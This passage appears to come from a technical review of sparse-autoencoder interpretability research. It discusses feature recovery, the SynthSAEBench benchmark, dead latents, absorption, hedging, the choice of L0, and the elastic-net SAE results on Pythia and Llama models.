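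Only an activation vector that contains one feature without the other favours the correct directions. For example, the vector (1, 0) needs one latent in the first dictionary and two in the second. If no text in a corpus produces such a vector, more text of the same kind will not help the autoencoder learn the correct directions, but a small amount of different text might.

For features that sometimes occur apart, there is a more hopeful result. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, consider a dictionary with $m$ latents, trained to a nearly optimal loss with the right sparsity. They prove that it recovers every feature whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

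$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where the sum covers all features beyond the $m$ most common and $C$ is a constant. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the number of features that this guarantees grows as $\sqrt{m}$, so a dictionary 100 times as wide is sure to recover about ten times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than the theorem promises.

The theorem describes the loss over the whole distribution of text, as if data were unlimited. Like the results on Claude 3 Sonnet, it suggests that recovering a rarer feature takes a wider dictionary or text in which the feature is more common.

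Peng and colleagues also tested the theory's prediction that SAEs trained on different text are more likely to share features that are common in both training sets. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on embeddings from two models, using five training sets, some of which overlapped. Between any two sets, 26–59% of decoder directions had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and features common in both sets were more likely to match, as predicted. Differences in the text do not explain all the unmatched latents, because changing only the seed also changes many latents.

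### *SynthSAEBench*

*SynthSAEBench*, released in February 2026, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and imitates several properties of real text. It generates each activation vector in four steps:

1. Choose which features are active. The most common feature has a 40% chance and the rarest 0.05%, and some features tend to appear together.
2. Apply a hierarchy. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time.
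3. Give each active feature a strength, usually around 4 or 5. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength, add the results together, and add a small constant vector.

On average, 34 features are active. Each feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. The developers, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

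They recommend a dictionary of only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have far fewer latents than the models have features. An SAE of this size trains on 200 million samples in 15–20 minutes on a single H100 GPU. Even the rarest feature should appear about 100,000 times in those samples, so no feature lacks examples.

The main score treats each latent as a detector of the feature whose direction it matches best, then averages the F1 scores. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest average, about 0.88. In these SAEs, the first 128 latents, the first 512 and the first 2,048 must each reconstruct the activation vector without the later latents, which encourages general latents to come first. Simple classifiers trained on fewer than 2 million labelled activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to detect these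 features accurately. The SAEs had over 100 times as many samples but no labels.

An SAE could reconstruct well without finding the right features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, explained the most variance but had poor F1 scores. With the features packed into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance, but their latents matched the true features less well.

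Korznikov and colleagues found a larger gap between variance explained and features recovered on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0 (20). BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in at least one setting.

*SynthSAEBench* assumes that every feature is a single direction, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate. An SAE that fails on synthetic data made to suit it will probably also struggle on a language model, but a high score would not show that it works on one.

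### Dead latents at low L0

BatchTopK SAEs, and especially Matryoshka SAEs, had more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher L0 values, even though both used an auxiliary loss like AuxK. These latents still fired occasionally.

Rarity does not explain such a latent here, though it might in a language model, where the latent could track a rare but useful concept. The rarest feature should appear about 500 times in the million samples that the developers used for the count, so a latent that stays inactive throughout misses nearly every appearance of any feature it might track. The developers think training had settled into a poor local minimum. MacMillan and Ouellette had a similar problem with their sparsest SAEs.

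The auxiliary loss caused part of the dead-latent problem in Matryoshka SAEs. The standard version trains every dead latent on what the full dictionary fails to reconstruct. But the first 128 latents must also reconstruct the input on their own, and their error is much larger than the full dictionary's. Computing a separate auxiliary loss for each group of latents reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

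Matching Pursuit SAEs never had dead latents in these tests, even though their latents matched the true features poorly.

### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent stops firing on inputs for which the SAE has a more specific latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent for US cities that does not fire on New York or Detroit because a latent for the specific city fires instead.

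Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents "US city" and (0, 1) represents "Detroit". Other US cities produce the activation (1, 0), and Detroit produces (1, 1). If the dictionary has one latent for each feature, both fire on Detroit with a value of 1, and their L1 sum is 2.

Now suppose the Detroit latent has the decoder direction (0.71, 0.71). With a value of 1.41, it reconstructs (1, 1) alone, so the general latent can stay at zero. The encoder directions (1, −1) for the general latent and (0, 1.41) for the Detroit latent produce this behaviour. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the L1 sum is lower and one fewer latent fires. Training for sparsity therefore favours a "US city" latent that does not fire on Detroit.

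Absorption can happen here because every mention of Detroit is also a mention of a US city. More text only adds examples on which absorption lowers the loss. A different corpus would not help much either, since the relationship comes from the meaning of the concepts rather than the choice of documents.

Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAEs for Gemini embeddings. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent responded to inputs starting with "a" and fired on 88–100% of those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". In a dictionary of 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent still fired on all the "ah" inputs but on only 24–39% of the other three groups, each of which had its own latent. The decoder directions of these new latents contained part of the general "a" direction, just as the Detroit latent contains part of "US city".

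Chanin and colleagues say that absorption gets worse as the dictionary widens, but Peng and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide dictionary with the right sparsity recovers both the general and the specific features. The proof assumes that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one. If Detroit produced (1, 2), for example, the absorbing latent would need a value of 2.83 to supply the second coordinate. That value would also add 2 to the first coordinate, so the general latent would have to contribute −1, which it cannot do.

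Their experiments partly support this. Across letter prefixes, places and species, dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 latents were best at detecting every level of the hierarchy. Detection of the "a" prefix got worse as width increased, then recovered. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per input as the largest ones, so too low an L0 probably caused it. These results are for embeddings of whole texts and may not apply to a language model's residual stream.

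### Hedging

Hedging occurs when an SAE is too narrow to have separate latents for two correlated features. The SAE then mixes part of the feature that lacks a latent into the other feature's latent.

Suppose the SAE in the city example has only one latent, and a quarter of the US cities in the text are Detroit. If the latent's encoder and decoder both point along (1, 0), it reconstructs the other cities perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on Detroit, for an average of 0.25. If they point along (0.96, 0.28), the error is 0.08 on other cities and 0.46 on Detroit, for an average of 0.17. The second latent has the lower loss, although it mixes the two features and represents neither correctly. Chanin and colleagues found that a stronger L1 penalty does not prevent this kind of mixing, because the latent fires on the same tokens either way.

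More tokens in the same proportions would not change the latent's best direction, but different proportions would. If half the cities were Detroit, for example, the best direction would be about (0.85, 0.53). Hedging may therefore be one reason SAEs trained on different text learn different directions for the same concept.

A latent can mix in a correlated feature that has no latent of its own, even when the two features do not form a hierarchy. If the features tend to appear together, the latent can include some of the missing feature, though a strong enough L1 penalty may prevent this when the correlation is weak. If they tend to appear apart, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing feature, and the penalty does not help. In Chanin and colleagues' examples without a hierarchy, an SAE with a latent for each feature learned both correctly despite the correlation.

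To measure hedging in language models, the researchers trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and continued training for another 250 million. They also continued training the original SAEs on the same additional tokens, so that any difference came from the added latents, not the extra data. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part of its direction that a new latent now covers. They measured this change and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

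Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, the new latent responded to links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links.

A wider dictionary reduces hedging but can increase absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their first groups of latents act like very narrow SAEs and hedge more. Chanin and colleagues gave these groups less weight in the loss so that the two errors would partly cancel out. This improved several benchmark scores, but they do not expect one set of weights to fix both problems for every feature.

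### The wrong L0

An SAE can also mix features when it has enough latents but too few can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of samples, so that an average of two were active per sample (a true L0 of 2). The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component instead.

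The problem was worse in the dataset with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was set to 5, it affected every latent. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. When too few latents can fire, a mixed latent can partly reconstruct a feature whose own latent cannot fire.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected loss. More samples give a better estimate of that loss, so training moves towards the wrong dictionary more reliably. The result also undermines the common practice of ranking SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0, because that ranking would have favoured the wrong dictionary here.

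An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many others were correct. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end. This is another reason to start with many active latents and reduce the number gradually, as He, Shu and colleagues did for *Llama Scope*.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary. Latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions. On the artificial data, the average similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs detected known concepts best at the L0 their method selected. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. The right L0 also depends on the training text, so a value that works for web pages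 may be wrong for chat transcripts or medical questions.

### Do similar directions cause dead latents?

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that latents can die because sparse coding is unstable when dictionary directions are very similar, not merely because the data lack diversity.

For a fixed dictionary, the loss with an L1 penalty defines a best code for every activation vector, and the encoder has to predict that code in one step. Suppose two decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1). The best code for the activation (5, 0) uses only the first latent, and the best code for (4.975, 0.5) uses only the second. The activations are 0.5 apart, but their codes, (5, 0) and (0, 5), are about 7.1 apart, so the code changes about 14 times as much as the activation. If the directions were perpendicular, the code and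 the activation would change by the same amount.

A one-layer encoder needs very large weights to follow such abrupt changes. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training instead pushes the pre-activations of the difficult latents below zero, where those latents get no gradient. More data of the same kind would still contain the similar directions.

Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net SAE, has the loss

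$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i f_i + \lambda_2 \|f\|_2^2.$$

The last term penalises large values, which tends to spread them across similar latents and makes the best code change more smoothly. For fixed weights $w_i$, they prove that the code can change by at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times as much as the activation. With the $\lambda_2$ of 0.0001 they used for Llama 3.1 8B, this limit is about 35, which would still allow the 14-fold change in the example.

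The weights $w_i$ give latents that have been active a lower L1 penalty, which reduces shrinkage, and inactive ones a higher penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues at one point say that more latents survive because the most active ones are penalized more heavily, but this is the opposite of what their formula does. The higher penalty on inactive latents should, by itself, make them more likely to die, which is why the adaptive weights are delayed until after a warm-up period. The last term therefore seems a more likely reason for any improvement in survival.

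They tested the method on artificial data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions and 16 features active at a time. In the hardest setting, all the directions shared a large component, so any two had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. At an L0 of about 16, 97.7% of latents were dead in the TopK SAE and 40.9% in theirs. At an L0 of about 32, 96.5% and 41.0% were dead. Their SAE also explained more variance than the TopK SAE, 51% compared with 47% at the lower L0 and 67% compared with 55% at the higher one. When the directions had no shared component, all the methods worked reasonably well.

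This shows that severe losses of latents can occur when directions are highly similar, but not that unstable codes cause them. If the active features all have positive strengths, the shared component also adds a large constant part to every activation vector, which can kill most TopK latents by itself, as in AlphaFold 3. Repeating the test with mean-centered data would help separate the two explanations.

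The results on language models are more mixed:

| Studied model | L0, about | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
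| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

The new method had fewer dead latents in five of the six comparisons but explained less variance in all of them. On Llama at an L0 of about 32, it kept nearly four times as many latents alive, yet explained less than half as much variance. Chaudhry and colleagues see this as a trade-off that favours using more of the dictionary. They did not test whether people could interpret the additional latents, so it is unclear whether those latents make up for the loss in explained variance.

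The directions in the Llama dictionaries, which had 131,072 latents, were also much less similar to one another than those in the artificial dictionary. The TopK versions contained some near-duplicates, but their median similarity score was 0.10–0.13, and 90% of scores were below 0.44. Instability from similar directions may affect some groups of latents, but it is a less convincing explanation for why 80% of the latents died.

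Training settings probably matter too. None of these SAEs used AuxK or resampling. Wang, Ge and colleagues also used neither when they trained TopK SAEs at nearly the same depth in the same model. Their SAEs had almost no dead latents at $k = 128$, though they were only a quarter as wide. Dead latents were also rarely a problem in *Llama Scope*, even in dictionaries as wide as these.

Chaudhry and colleagues accept that a lack of data may explain some of the remaining dead latents. Their Llama SAEs saw about 400 million tokens, and they suggest that highly specialised latents in such a wide dictionary may not have had enough examples to become active. Training the same SAEs for longer on new text would show how many of them more data can revive.
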